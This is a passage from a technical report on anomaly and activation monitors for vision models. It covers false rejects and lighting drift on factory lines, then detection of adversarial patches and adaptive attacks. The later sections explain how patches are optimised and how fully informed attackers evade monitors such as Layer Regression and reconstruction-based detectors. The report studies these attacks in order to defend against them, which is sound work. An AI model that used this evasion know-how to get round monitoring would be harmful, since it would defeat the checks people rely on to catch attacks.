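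How a plant defines "abnormal" also affects how many working parts it rejects. Suppose an etching step produces a slightly oval hole in a circuit board. The hole is outside its specification and unlike those in the training images, but it may still connect the two layers. If it does, an anomaly detector that correctly flags the hole causes the plant to reject a working board. To prevent this kind of false reject, the plant would have to loosen the specification or add such holes to the examples of good parts, because a better detector would still flag them.

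No published study appears to have measured how much review work, scrap or lost production an activation monitor causes on a running production line. Baitieva and colleagues' false-reject rates are for defect detectors rather than activation monitors, and they come from stored images. A plant can collect the missing numbers by running a monitor for a few weeks and logging its alarms without diverting any parts. Staff would then inspect a sample of the flagged parts to estimate precision, and a sample of the unflagged parts to look for missed defects.

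The second sample has to be large because, at a base rate of 0.1 per cent, 1,000 randomly chosen parts would contain only about one abnormal part even if the monitor caught nothing. Sending known defective parts past the camera would measure recall with fewer parts, but only for defects that staff already know about.

### When the lighting changes

Engineers set the monitor's threshold using images from one period, but conditions under the camera later change. Lamps dim, dust settles on the lens and vibration shifts the camera. Yadav says overhead lighting that varies between shifts is a common cause of extra false rejects.

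A small change in the scores can cause many more false alarms when the threshold is strict. Suppose the scores of good parts follow a bell curve and the threshold is 3.09 standard deviations above their mean, for an FPR of 0.1 per cent. If a dimming lamp raises every score by one standard deviation, with no change in the parts themselves, the FPR becomes about 1.8 per cent. On the hypothetical line, false alarms rise from 100 a day to about 1,830.

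Benchmarks can hide this effect. MVTec states that the test images in MVTec AD 2 include lighting that the training images don't necessarily contain. *Reproducing INP-Former* (2026) used them to test a detector that tries to rebuild normal features and treats whatever it can't rebuild as a defect. Underexposure lowered the AUROC for whole images by 2.6 to 4.0 percentage points, depending on the version, while overexposure raised it by about 1 point. These figures don't show how many false alarms a change in lighting would cause, because the study compared dark images of defective parts only with dark images of good ones. If darkness raised both groups' scores equally, the AUROC wouldn't change, but a threshold set in normal light could reject every good part.

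In Baitieva and colleagues' drift test, artificial noise, blur, shadows, colour changes and tilted views lowered PatchCore's average AUROC from 0.916 to 0.744. The other seven detectors ended below 0.66, and one of them, RD4AD, fell from 0.907 to 0.486, slightly worse than guessing. On photographs of aircraft engine blades with real changes of background, lighting and camera angle, PatchCore fell only from 0.719 to 0.703, but its score on the blades was poor to begin with.

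Baitieva and colleagues suggest that PatchCore copes better with drift because it doesn't use features from the first block, which may have hurt RD4AD and another detector, MSFlow. This is plausible because lighting alters the edges and colours that early layers respond to. But it can't be the full explanation, since SimpleNet uses features similar to PatchCore's and its AUROC still dropped from 0.807 to 0.565. Running PatchCore with and without the first block on the same drifted images would test the explanation properly.

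If the explanation is right, the first block would be a poor choice for detecting defects but a good one for monitoring the camera. Baitieva and colleagues say that most of the detectors they tested could be used to detect drift. But a single high score could come from either a scratch or a failing lamp.

Looking at many parts together can separate the two. A scratch usually affects one part, whereas a failing lamp affects every part after it starts to fail. In the example above, a shift of one standard deviation is impossible to recognise in a single score. The average of 100 independent scores has a tenth of the standard deviation of a single score, so the same shift is easy to see. The hypothetical line takes 100 images in under 90 seconds.

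A chart of average scores should have a lower limit as well as an upper one. A dirty lens blurs fine texture, which can make good and scratched parts look equally smooth. Scores may then fall, and defects may pass without an alarm. Zhang and colleagues show that SuperAD missed blurred objects in MVTec AD 2 and raised false alarms on bright reflections and air bubbles.

### Recalibrating without accepting defects

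When the chart shows a rise in scores, staff first have to find out whether the camera or the product has changed. They can photograph the same undamaged reference part at the start of each shift. If its score has risen too, the problem is the lamp, lens or camera position, and fixing it is better than adjusting the monitor to accept bad images. If the reference part's score hasn't changed, the product may have changed, perhaps because a supplier switched to a different coating.

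When an approved change alters a product, the detector needs new example images. Engineers can add these to a memory bank without retraining a network. *SuperADD* gives this as a reason for using a memory bank, since factories often need to introduce new products and designs quickly. PatchCore also needs relatively few images, and matched the best earlier methods on MVTec AD with a fifth of the normal training images. Until the new images are in the bank, the detector may reject every part made to the new design.

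Automatic recalibration is riskier. A worn tool might leave a faint scratch that gets slightly deeper every day. If software refits the detector each night on the parts that passed, the scratch gradually becomes part of the detector's baseline, and no alarm sounds. Comparing current parts with a fixed set of reference images from the original calibration would reveal the change, because the distance between them would keep growing.

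Mislabelled parts can do similar damage. In another of Baitieva and colleagues' tests, replacing 4 per cent of the good training images with defective ones lowered PatchCore's average AUROC from 0.892 to 0.873 and its AU-PRO from 0.914 to 0.819. PatchCore's way of thinning the bank may make this worse. It favours patches unlike those it has already kept, so it is likely to keep a scratch from a mislabelled part. Similar scratches on later parts then have a close match in the bank and receive low scores.

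*Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* modifies the score to average the distances to the nine nearest stored patches. This should reduce the problem, because one bad entry has less influence. The paper also describes correcting the bank with human feedback, and reports that how thinly a product's bank covered normal appearance predicted whether correction helped.

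### Operators who stop heeding alarms

The break-even formula assumes that reviewers examine the last alarm of a shift as carefully as the first. At 1.9 per cent precision, a reviewer would clear 53 good parts for each bad one, and might start clearing parts without looking. Axelsson believed that false alarms would quickly lead a security officer to ignore the system, even if the officer had time to investigate every one. He didn't test this, but it seems at least as likely on a factory line, where the reviewer has only seconds for each part.

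In the formula, inattention lowers h, the chance that the reviewer recognises a defect. If h falls from 0.75 to 0.25 in the earlier example with 5 per cent FPR, the damage from a defective part must exceed about $75, instead of $25, for quarantine to save money. The monitor's own recall stays at 95 per cent, but the monitor and reviewer together catch about 24 per cent of abnormal parts, down from 71 per cent.

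*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma in computer security, where acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. It proposes waiting before responding. On a production line, waiting for further alarms can help confirm that a lamp is failing, but not that a part is scratched, because each part passes the camera once and the next image shows a different part.

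A plant can instead make each review quicker and check that reviewers are paying attention. PatchCore's patch distances form a map of the image, so a screen can show the reviewer which spot caused the alarm. Supervisors can also slip marked defective parts into the tray and measure h by recording how many the reviewers find. If h falls, the plant has a reason to raise the threshold, even though the monitor will then miss more defects.

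## Signature scanning and anomaly detection against adversarial patches

An adversarial patch is a printed pattern designed to make a detector miss an object or misname it. The attacker can wear the patch on a shirt or stick it to a sign, and needs no access to the camera or its image files. *Signals Are All You Need* (2024) lists a third effect, in which the detector reports an object that isn't there. In *I Don't Know You, But I Can Catch You*, Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2024) call a patch that hides its wearer from the detector a hiding attack, and one that the detector mistakes for some object an appearing attack.

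To make a patch, an attacker pastes a pattern p onto many training images x, runs a model h on the results, and adjusts the pattern's pixels to reduce the loss

L(p) = −E[log Pr(h(A(x, p)) ∈ t(x))]

where A(x, p) is the image with the patch pasted in, t(x) is the set of outputs the attacker wants, and E is the average over the images. Averaging makes the pattern work on many people or signs instead of one photograph.

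An FGSM attack changes every pixel slightly, but a patch can change the pixels it covers as much as the printer allows. Its bold edges and colours should be easy to detect in an early layer, but also easy to confuse with those of a brightly patterned shirt.

Adversarial patches fail more often than is commonly assumed. *REAP* (2023), a benchmark of realistic patch attacks, found that existing attacks failed on most of its images, although success rates on simpler benchmarks were near 100 per cent. A 2025 test, described below, suggests the same. A failed attack is still worth an alarm, because the attacker may return with a better patch.

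### Signatures, anomalies and the trade between them

Antivirus software that uses signature scanning compares each new file with stored signatures of known threats and can block or quarantine a file that matches (phoenixNAP, *What Is Signature-Based Detection?*). The vendor adds signatures as analysts find new threats. Intrusion detection systems scan network traffic the same way, often by searching for a byte sequence from a known attack.

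The length of a signature's byte sequence largely determines how often it raises false alarms. In a million random bytes, a particular two-byte sequence appears about 15 times by chance, while a particular eight-byte sequence practically never does. But an attacker can evade the eight-byte signature by changing any one of its bytes, so people who write signatures look for a part of the attack that is essential for it to work.

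Anomaly detection instead starts from normal data, as do most of the monitors in this report. The usual claim is that it can catch new attacks that signatures miss but raises many false alarms, while signatures raise few on known attacks.

Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson examined this trade-off for network security in *Outside the Closed World* (2010). Researchers had published many anomaly detectors for network intrusions, yet operators mostly ran signature systems. Sommer and Paxson argued that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to its training examples than at finding things unlike any of them. A spam filter learns from both spam and ordinary mail, but an anomaly detector learns only from examples of normal activity.

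They also noted that analysts have to investigate every false alarm, that normal traffic varies widely, and that researchers had little realistic data for testing. An alarm meant only that some traffic was unusual, so the analyst still had to work out whether it was an attack. They did not rule out anomaly detection, but advised developers to pick a narrow target and understand why their features should reveal it. Operators have since remained reluctant to deploy detectors that raise frequent, unexplained alarms.

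Most of this applies to cameras too. Street scenes vary at least as much as network traffic, and an unusual texture might be a patch, a patterned scarf or wet leaves on the lens. Attacks are probably much rarer than factory defects, which makes high precision even harder to achieve.

Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDetect*, tested whether anomaly detectors from industrial inspection could find patches in images of military vehicles. They found that neither these detectors nor existing specialised methods worked well enough. They had expected some difficulty because industrial defects are usually small and the normal parts nearly identical, which isn't true of vehicles in a landscape. Their own detector is trained to reconstruct slices of images and flags the slices it reconstructs badly. It did better in their tests, but it works on pixels rather than activations, and it was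 designed to find patches planted in training data before a model is trained on them.

### Matching images by hash

The closest equivalent of an antivirus signature for a patch is a hash, a short string of bits computed from an image. A cryptographic hash changes completely when one pixel changes by one brightness level, so it matches only identical copies of a file. It is useless for a patch in front of a camera, because sensor noise alone makes every frame different, even from the same angle.

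*Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson et al., 2021), a critique of scanning on people's phones, explains that perceptual hashes can still match an image after it is re-encoded or resized, and in some cases after it is cropped or rotated. It also notes that the method finds only images that are nearly or exactly the same as known ones, that it produces some false positives, and that knowledgeable people can evade it.

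One simple perceptual hash shrinks an image to an 8-by-8 grid of grey squares and writes 64 bits, a 1 for each square brighter than the average and a 0 for each other square. Two images match if their hashes differ by at most a chosen number of bits.

A patch fills only a small part of the frame, so the software has to hash many crops of each frame. A flat patch viewed from 60 degrees to one side looks half as wide as it does from the front. Stretching the crop back to a square can undo most of this narrowing, but it can't undo folds in a shirt, a shadow across one corner, or a hand in front of the pattern, each of which flips bits in the hash. An engineer can store hashes of many views or allow more bits to differ when matching hashes.

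Both remedies produce collisions, which are matches between unrelated images. If hashes were random, two unrelated ones would differ in 10 bits or fewer about once in 100 million comparisons, and in 20 bits or fewer about once in 540. A system that stores 1,000 hashes and checks 300 crops per frame makes 300,000 comparisons per frame. With a tolerance of 10 bits, it would find a false match in about 0.3 per cent of frames, or roughly five a minute at 30 frames a second. With a tolerance of 20 bits, there would be about 550 false matches in every frame. False matches would probably be more common with real images, because skies and walls produce similar hashes far more often than chance would predict.

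Looser matching also does not help against a new patch. An attacker who starts the optimisation from a different random pattern may produce one that looks quite different but works just as well.

One practical advantage of hash lists is that people can share them without sharing the images. Abelson and colleagues describe how organisations that fight child abuse distribute hashes so that companies can find illegal pictures without possessing them. Car makers could similarly exchange hashes of patches found on the road without sharing working patches.

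### Catching the attacker's queries

Hashing is more promising when an attacker has to experiment on the defended model itself. An attacker without a copy of the network can still build an adversarial image by repeatedly changing an image slightly, submitting it, and checking whether the model's confidence has moved. Each image may look ordinary on its own, but hashing could reveal that it closely resembles the previous one.

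Blacklight, which Li, Shan and colleagues published in 2022, looks for sequences of similar queries. It rounds each query's pixel values coarsely, hashes many short, overlapping runs of them, and keeps a small selection of the hashes as the query's fingerprint. If a new fingerprint shares enough hashes with an earlier one, Blacklight flags the query.

Overlapping runs make the fingerprint hard to disturb with a small change. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values and 3,053 runs of 20 values. Changing one value affects at most 20 of those runs, so at least 3,033 hashes stay the same. Blacklight doesn't need examples of attacks or a model of normal images, and it doesn't read activations.

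This suits an online service that labels pictures for strangers, but it suits a car much less, because consecutive frames from the car's camera are nearly identical and would look like an attack. It also can't detect a patch that the attacker developed on a private copy of the model, since the service never receives the trial images. Researchers have since designed query attacks that keep successive images further apart.

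### The Liang study

A signature can record a trait that many patches share, rather than one particular pattern. *We Can Always Catch You* (Liang, Li and Huang, 2021) looks for such a trait in existing patches that hide people from detectors such as YOLO. It uses visual explanations, which mark the parts of an image that most influence a network's output. This approach is sensible because a small patch can hide a whole person only by having an outsized influence on the output, whatever is printed on it.

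They built a fast defence on this trait and found it effective against existing patches. They measured how many of the people hidden by patches the detector found again, which matters for surveillance. This doesn't show how often the defence would raise a false alarm over an ordinary patterned shirt. The explanation also depends on the network's output, so the result provides little evidence about monitoring early layers.

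Liang and colleagues then attacked their own defence. They changed the patch-generating algorithm to produce patches without the signature, and these evaded the defence. Earlier patches had shared the signature, but a patch could hide a person without it.

Their second method uses no signature. A person hidden from the detector in the full image may still be detectable in part of it, such as a crop of the head and shoulders, and the method treats this inconsistency as a sign of attack. It therefore checks whether the detector's outputs are consistent rather than whether early activations look normal. Liang and colleagues report that it caught the existing patches, the patches built to evade the signature, and other types of attack, without using examples of any of them.

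Anomaly detection does not depend on known attacks, but it needs more computation than signature scanning. If a detector takes 10 milliseconds per image and the method checks the full image and then 20 crops one after another, each frame takes 210 milliseconds, while a camera running at 30 frames a second produces a new frame every 33 milliseconds. Using fewer crops or processing them in parallel would reduce the time, but signature scanning will usually still be faster.

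An object detector's output on a crop can also differ from its output on the full frame without an attack. Enlarging part of a street scene may let the detector find a distant pedestrian who was too small to detect in the full frame. Flagging that difference would be a false alarm for a patch detector but correct for a monitor meant to catch missed objects, and in a car that alarm might be more useful than one for patches.

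### Learning from attacks or from clean images

Many recent detectors use a classifier trained on attacked images instead of stored signatures. What the classifier learns works somewhat like a flexible signature. *Neural Fingerprints for Adversarial Attack Detection* (Fisher, Shahar and Resheff, 2024) illustrates how this differs from anomaly detection, because it describes a detector that can work either way. The detector reads the last layers of the network and was tested on faint changes to whole images, not on patches.

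Despite the name, a neural fingerprint isn't a hash. It is the average activation of a small, random set of units:

F_S(x) = (1/d) Σ_{j∈S} a_j(x)

where S is the set and d is the number of units in it. For each class, Fisher and colleagues fit one bell curve to the fingerprint's values on clean images and another to its values on images that an attack has pushed into that class. They use many fingerprints and, treating them as independent, add up the evidence:

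Σ_i log P_clean(F_i) − Σ_i log P_attack(F_i)

A low total means the image looks more like an attack than like a normal member of the class. The anomaly-detection version drops the second sum and flags any image that is unlikely under the clean curves.

A monitor that uses only the clean distribution can disagree with one that compares the clean and attacked distributions. Suppose a fingerprint averages 2 on clean images and 3 on attacked ones, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for each. An attacked image with a value of 2.8 is only 1.6 standard deviations from the clean mean, so a clean-only monitor with a limit of 2 standard deviations accepts it. But that value is about 3.3 times as likely under the attacked distribution as under the clean one.

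Suppose a new kind of attack lowers the value to 0.5. This is 3 standard deviations below the clean mean, so the clean-only monitor flags it. But it is 5 standard deviations below the mean for known attacks, so the comparison rates a clean image as about 3,000 times as likely as an attack and accepts the input.

Fisher and colleagues also use attack examples to choose sets of units. They sample sets at random and keep those whose values differ most between clean and attacked images. The anomaly-detection version has no attacked images to compare, so it uses the random sets without this selection.

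### Patches in the first layer

*SpaNN* (Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg, 2025) provides the best evidence that early activations reveal patches. Its detector uses only the output of the first convolutional layer of the network it protects. It sums the layer's channels at each position into a single map M, in which a patch tends to appear as a dense region of strong activations.

An older detector, Themis, also looks for dense regions in the first layer. It uses a fixed threshold to decide which activations count as strong, then covers each suspicious region and checks whether the network's output changes. The right threshold depends on the network and the images, and an attacker who knows the threshold can try to keep the patch's activations below it.

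SpaNN uses 20 thresholds instead of one. For each fraction β from 0 to 0.95, in steps of 0.05, it marks every position where

M_ij ≥ β · max(M)

and groups adjacent marked positions into clusters. It then records the number of marked positions, the number of clusters, the average distance between points within a cluster, and how much that distance varies between clusters. A small neural network reads the resulting 80 numbers and returns a score between 0 and 1.

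A sequence of thresholds can reveal a patch because the number of marked positions drops suddenly once the threshold exceeds the activations in the rest of the scene. Suppose the patch has activations between 8 and 10 and the rest of the scene lies between 2 and 4. A threshold of 1 marks every position, forming one large cluster. At 5, only the patch remains, and at 9 it starts to break up. In an ordinary scene with activations spread evenly from 0 to 10, the marked positions would thin out more gradually. With two patches, the drop would still be sudden but would leave two clusters.

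Byrd Victorica and colleagues tested SpaNN on YOLOv2, an old object detector, and on a ResNet-50 classifier. For YOLOv2, they trained SpaNN on patches made with one method and tested it on a different, more natural-looking patch. Training took few images. For INRIA, a collection of pictures of people, they used about 120 clean photographs and their attacked versions.

The table gives percentage accuracy on equal numbers of clean and attacked images, so guessing would score 50. It counts only attacks that changed the output. Jedi looks for regions of irregular pixels and checks whether covering them changes the output. NAPGuard is an object detector trained to recognise patches, which makes it the closest of the four to a signature scanner. Pascal VOC is a collection of everyday photographs.

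| Test | SpaNN | Themis | Jedi | NAPGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INRIA, one patch per object | 90.2 | 87.9 | 68.9 | 65.9 |
| INRIA, two patches per object | 95.1 | 92.6 | 62.3 | 70.5 |
| Pascal VOC, one patch per object | 86.1 | 80.5 | 65.2 | 56.7 |
| Pascal VOC, two patches per object | 91.2 | 83.5 | 62.3 | 65.1 |
| ImageNet, one patch | 96.7 | 97.7 | 89.1 | 69.8 |
| ImageNet, four patches | 97.3 | 57.8 | 80.0 | 88.7 |

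The two detectors that start from the first layer did best on all the object-detection tests. Themis assumes a single patch per image, which explains why its performance collapses with four patches. SpaNN's lead over Themis on INRIA is weak evidence that it is better, because the accuracies in the first row fit a test with 66 successful attacks and 66 clean images, on which SpaNN made 13 mistakes and Themis 16. Its lead on Pascal VOC is more convincing because that test set is much larger.

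Those 66 successes came from 288 attacked images, so only about 23 per cent of the attacks changed the output enough to count as successful. Themis and Jedi raise an alarm only if covering a region changes the output, so they tend to miss attacks that fail. SpaNN reads activations, which helps it detect these attacks too. On failed single-patch attacks on ImageNet, its accuracy was still 96.4 per cent, while Themis fell to 59.2 and Jedi to 49.8.

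The comparison with NAPGuard on ImageNet favours SpaNN, which was trained on patches made by the same method as the test patches, while NAPGuard was trained on patches from its own benchmark. NAPGuard's score of 69.8 per cent was better than guessing, but it supports the claim that detectors built from known attacks perform poorly on unfamiliar ones.

Accuracy on a balanced test is a poor measure of the false-alarm rate (FPR). It is the average of recall and (1 − FPR), so an accuracy of 90.2 per cent is compatible with an FPR anywhere from zero to almost 20 per cent. Byrd Victorica and colleagues describe SpaNN's false-alarm rate as very low. They also used each detector's best setting, which nobody could identify in advance without labelled attacks.

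The main tests didn't repeat the method on deeper layers either, so they show that the first layer can be enough to detect a patch, but not that it is the best layer to use. This is still more than the Karlsruhe traffic-sign thesis showed, because its detectors always received the image along with the activations.

### The same detector without attack examples

Byrd Victorica and colleagues also trained a version of SpaNN on clean images alone. They gave the small network random numbers labelled as abnormal in place of attacked images. Both versions use the same layer, features and classifier design, so they allow an unusually direct comparison between learning from attacks and detecting anomalies.

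The next table shows accuracy over successful and failed attacks together, with 20 thresholds and one patch per object. The overall figures for the new patch in the version trained on attacks combine its separate results for the two groups.

| Dataset and patch | Trained on attacks | Trained on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| INRIA, patch made by the training method | 97.6 | 96.2 |
| INRIA, new patch | 91.7 | 87.5 |
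| Pascal VOC, patch made by the training method | 95.7 | 84.2 |
| Pascal VOC, new patch | 85–86 | 71.7 |

The clean-only version did worse on the new patch on both datasets, the opposite of what we would expect from the usual trade-off. Training on one kind of patch evidently helped the classifier detect another.

When the patch changed, the version trained on attacks lost 6 points on INRIA and about 10 on Pascal VOC. The version trained only on clean images lost 9 and 12 points, although it was trained on neither patch. Much of the drop must therefore come from the new patch being harder to detect, rather than from its being unfamiliar. The new patch looks more natural, which may make it stand out less.

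The clean-only version was also sensitive to the number of thresholds. With 50 instead of 20, its accuracy on the new patch rose to 91.8 per cent on INRIA and fell to 62.4 per cent on Pascal VOC. An engineer without attack examples would have no good way to choose the number.

These results cover only one new patch, which still worked by hiding objects. An attack that affects the first layer in an entirely different way, such as a nearly transparent sticker over the lens, might reverse the ranking.

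### What has a direct comparison

Studies are hard to compare because they use different models, patches and measures. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection* (Winter, Martini and colleagues, 2026) says that attacks or defences for object detectors are nearly impossible to compare thoroughly without standard tests. NAPGuard's benchmark has 25 types of patch but only a few images without a patch, so it measures recall much better than false alarms.

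*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) argues that accuracy at detecting patches is a poor basis for comparing defences, because a defence can find patches well without protecting the object detector equally well. It measures average precision and the attack's success rate instead. These are the right measures for a system that removes the patch and carries on. For a monitor that only decides whether to quarantine a frame, detection accuracy is still relevant, but reporting recall and the false positive rate separately would be more useful.

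The percentages in the table below come from the two versions of SpaNN, with one patch per object. An asterisk marks an entry inferred from how the method works, without evidence from a direct comparison.

| | Hashes of known patches | Classifier trained on attacks | Monitor fitted to clean images | Consistency between crops and frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known attacks | Good for near-copies, worse at new angles* | 96–98% accuracy | 84–96% accuracy | Catches existing patches |
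| New attacks | Misses patches that look different* | 85–92% accuracy | 72–88% accuracy | Catches patches that evaded a signature |
| False alarms | Few with strict matching, many with loose* | Probably fewer than with clean images only* | Depend on how varied normal scenes are* | More likely with small or partly hidden objects* |
| Upkeep | New hashes for every patch and view* | New training examples as attacks change* | Refitting when the camera or scenes change* | Little, beyond resetting the threshold* |
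| Speed | Slows with more crops and hashes* | Same features as the clean-only version | Same features as the version trained on attacks | Several passes through the detector* |

SpaNN's running time doesn't depend on the number of patches, but it grows roughly in proportion to the number of thresholds. Ten thresholds gave nearly the same accuracy as 20. Clean images take slightly longer than attacked ones because their activations are more uniform, which leaves the clustering step more to process. This is a drawback for a monitor, since nearly all the images it processes will be clean.

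### Combining the two

Liang and colleagues recommend using their two methods together. The simplest way is to raise an alarm whenever either method does. For example, a signature scanner might catch 95 per cent of known patches and 5 per cent of new ones, with false alarms on 0.01 per cent of frames. An anomaly monitor might catch 60 per cent of each, with false alarms on 1 per cent of frames. If their errors are independent, together they would catch 98 per cent of known patches and 62 per cent of new ones. The combined false-alarm rate would be about 1.01 per cent, nearly all of it from the anomaly monitor.

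The system can respond differently to the two kinds of alarm. At 30 frames a second, the anomaly monitor in this example raises 18 false alarms a minute, which might be tolerable if each one only quarantines a frame. The scanner raises about 11 false alarms an hour, so its alarms could justify a more disruptive response, such as alerting a guard. A match also shows the guard which known patch the input resembles, which provides some of the explanation that Sommer and Paxson found missing from anomaly alarms.

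Another arrangement puts a fast detector first and runs a slower check only on the frames it flags. *Saliuitl* (2025), a method for removing patches, uses a separate detection stage because without one, a system spends time repairing images that contain no patch, and the repairs can make the model less accurate on them. If a first-layer monitor takes 5 milliseconds and flags 5 per cent of frames, and a consistency check takes 200 milliseconds, the average is 15 milliseconds per frame. If each detector has an FPR of 5 per cent and a recall of 90 per cent, and their errors are independent, requiring both to agree would lower the FPR to 0.25 per cent and the recall to 81 per cent.

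Processing averages 15 milliseconds per frame, but once a patch is in view, the first stage may flag every frame, and each flagged frame takes 205 milliseconds. An attacker could therefore slow the system even if the second stage recognises the patch every time. The system needs a fallback that works without the second stage's results, or a limit on how many frames it sends to that stage.

Over time, the anomaly monitor can supply the signature scanner with new signatures. When a reviewer confirms that a quarantined frame contains a patch, engineers can store its hash, add the image to the classifier's training set and send the update to other cameras. Because a patch on a road sign stays in place, an alarm from the first car to pass it could protect later cars.

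Attackers can also exploit a shared list of signatures. Anyone who can print a known patch can reliably trigger the alarm, and if that alarm makes cars brake, the patch can cause harm without fooling the object detector. A signature match alone is therefore not a good reason to brake, even though it is good evidence that a known pattern is present.

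## Tests with attackers who know the monitor

Most of the attacks in the previous sections targeted only the vision model. The exceptions were the C&W attack with access to MeetSafe's score and the patches that Liang and colleagues designed to evade their own signature. These are adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows about the monitor and tries to fool both it and the model at once. Even a monitor that catches nearly every ordinary attack may miss all of them.

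### What the attacker knows

An unaware attacker may know every weight of the model but builds images as if no monitor existed. A query-only attacker can submit images and watch the response, such as a label, a refusal or a car that brakes, but can't inspect the software. A fully informed attacker has the model, the monitor and its threshold. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) also tested an attacker who knows how the monitor works and has a similar one, but not the one in use.

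An attacker who has full knowledge of the monitor can optimise an image against the monitor's score as well as the model. To make an ordinary adversarial image, the attacker's software adjusts the pixels to increase the model's error. An activation monitor computes its score from the same pixels, so the software can also calculate how each pixel affects that score.

Suppose the monitor raises an alarm when an image scores above 3, and two different changes to an image of a stop sign would each make the model classify it as a speed limit sign. The first change gives a score of 9 and the second a score of 2. Only an attacker who knows about the monitor has a reason to prefer the second. The monitor stops this attacker only if every change that causes the error gives a score above 3. This condition is hard to meet because the attacker can adjust 3,072 values in a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels,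 while the monitor usually checks a single score.

One detector tested in the 2017 paper was a small network that read a classifier's inner convolutional layers and was trained on attacked images. A fully informed attacker defeated it completely with images that the classifier got wrong and the detector accepted.

Several recent detectors try to take away the attacker's freedom by checking a relationship between layers that an attack should find hard to preserve.

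### Predicting late features from early ones

Mumcu and Yilmaz (2025), in *Universal and Efficient Detection of Adversarial Data*, rely on an attack's effect tending to grow with depth. The early layers should therefore stay close to normal while the late ones move far from it.

The Layer Regression detector joins slices of the activations from a few early or middle layers into one list, v. A small network m, trained only on clean images, uses v to predict a_{n−1}(x), the features just before the vision model's final scores. The detector's score is the mean squared difference between m(v) and a_{n−1}(x).

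Suppose a late feature is 4.1 on a clean stop sign and the network predicts 4.0 from the early activations, a squared error of 0.01. An attack pushes the feature to 7.0 but hardly changes the early activations, so the prediction only moves to 4.2. The squared error rises to 7.84.

*Detecting Adversarial Examples* (Mumcu and Yilmaz, 2024), an earlier version of the work, compared choices of layers in a transformer with 25 attention layers, trained on CIFAR-100. The table gives the AUROC against two attacks, PGD and PIF, which were not designed with the detector in mind.

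| Layers used for the prediction | PGD | PIF |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.697 | 0.744 |
| 5th, 6th and 7th | 0.867 | 0.972 |
| 8th, 13th and 17th | 0.751 | 0.746 |
| Last attention layer | 0.567 | 0.521 |

An attack disturbs the first layer least, but that layer is so far from the late features that a small network predicts them poorly from it. The late features are easy to predict from the last attention layer, but the attack has already disturbed it. Layers 5 to 7 are a compromise. On a ResNet-50, the detector uses the 5th, 8th and 13th convolutional layers.

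The detector averaged an AUROC of 0.976 across six networks, seven attacks and two datasets, compared with 0.829 for the best rival. It took 0.4 milliseconds per image on a powerful desktop computer. The clean test images were limited to those the network classified correctly, which may have made false alarms look rarer than they would be in use.

All these attackers knew the classifier but not the detector. In 2024, Mumcu and Yilmaz left attacking both at once to future work. In the published version, they suggest shuffling the order of the slices at runtime to hinder adaptive attacks. With three slices, only six orders are possible, so an attacker who knew the scheme could look for an image that passes under all of them.

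A deeper difficulty is that the argument for the detector requires the small network to be stable, meaning that a small change in the early activations barely changes its prediction. But the classifier's own deep layers lack this stability, which is why adversarial images exist. The closer the small network comes to copying those layers, the more likely it is to share their weakness. (The 2024 paper presented the growth of attacks from the first layer to the last as a theorem. The 2025 version calls it a conjecture.)

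### Reconstructing layers in reverse

The detector in *A Few Large Shifts* works in the opposite direction, using small networks trained only on clean images to reconstruct each intermediate layer from the last hidden layer. If an attack causes a sudden jump between two layers, the reconstructions of the layers before the jump should be wrong.

The score rises with the average reconstruction error and with how concentrated the errors are. For L − 1 intermediate layers, the concentration factor is log(L − 1) − H, where H is the entropy of the errors after a softmax turns them into shares. With four intermediate layers and equal shares, H is log 4 and the factor is zero. If one layer has a 97 per cent share and the other three have 1 per cent each, the factor is about 1.2.

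This test can miss attacks that mainly change the final scores. A second test therefore applies up to six transformations that the detector has learned on clean images. They change a normal image's intermediate features but barely change its prediction. An adversarial image is often close to the boundary between two classes, so its prediction should change much more than its features do. The combined detector puts the results of the two tests on a common scale and adds their squares.

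Against attackers who didn't know about the detector, the combined detector's AUROC on CIFAR-10 was between 0.96 and nearly 1. The paper then tested it with Orthogonal-PGD, a 2021 attack designed to evade detectors, and gave the attacker full access to the classifier and the detector. The next table shows robust accuracy, the percentage of attacked images that the classifier still got right or the detector flagged.

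| Detector | Changes up to 2.5 of 255 levels, 5% FPR | Same changes, 50% FPR | Changes up to 8 levels, 5% FPR | Same changes, 50% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined detector | 75.4 | 99.6 | 33.7 | 80.8 |
| BEYOND | 88.4 | 98.8 | 13.8 | 48.2 |
| DLA | 62.6 | 83.7 | 0.0 | 28.2 |
| Trapdoor | 0.0 | 7.0 | 0.0 | 8.0 |

BEYOND, which uses a separate network to compare an image with altered copies of itself, did better against the smaller changes. The new detector did better against the larger ones, but the attacker still beat it on two thirds of the images at 5 per cent FPR. The 80.8 per cent in the last column requires flagging half of all normal images.

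These figures may be too favourable. The paper acknowledges that an attack could disrupt several layers and the final scores at once, and it leaves attacks designed to break its central assumption to future work. The common scale also makes it harder to test gradient-based attacks, because it ranks each score among the clean scores, and most tiny changes to the image don't change the rank. The attack has no direction to follow unless the tester replaces the stepped ranking with a smooth curve.

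### Students that imitate a teacher

*Unsupervised adversarial attack detection via student–teacher-based anomaly detection* (Rojas, 2025), a master's thesis at Leiden University, adapts a method for finding defects in manufactured parts. A "teacher" network computes features from an image, and ten smaller "student" networks learn to reproduce them. The students train only on clean images, so they should match the teacher's features closely on normal inputs and poorly on abnormal ones.

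The detector measures the students' average squared error and the variance of their outputs. It standardises both numbers using clean images and adds them. For example, suppose there are three students and one feature. On a clean image, the teacher outputs 5.0 and the students output 4.9, 5.0 and 5.1, so the error and the variance are both about 0.007. On an attacked image, the teacher outputs 8.0 and the students output 5.5, 6.0 and 6.5, so the error rises to about 4.2 and the variance to about 0.17.

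In the industrial version, the teacher and students share one design. Rojas instead uses a ResNet-18 teacher with the same weights as the classifier under attack, and students with a different, simpler design. Any attack that fools the classifier should then also disturb the teacher, while the students are less likely to reproduce the disturbance. The students predict 512 features per position, the width of a ResNet-18's last stage, so the detector monitors a late layer.

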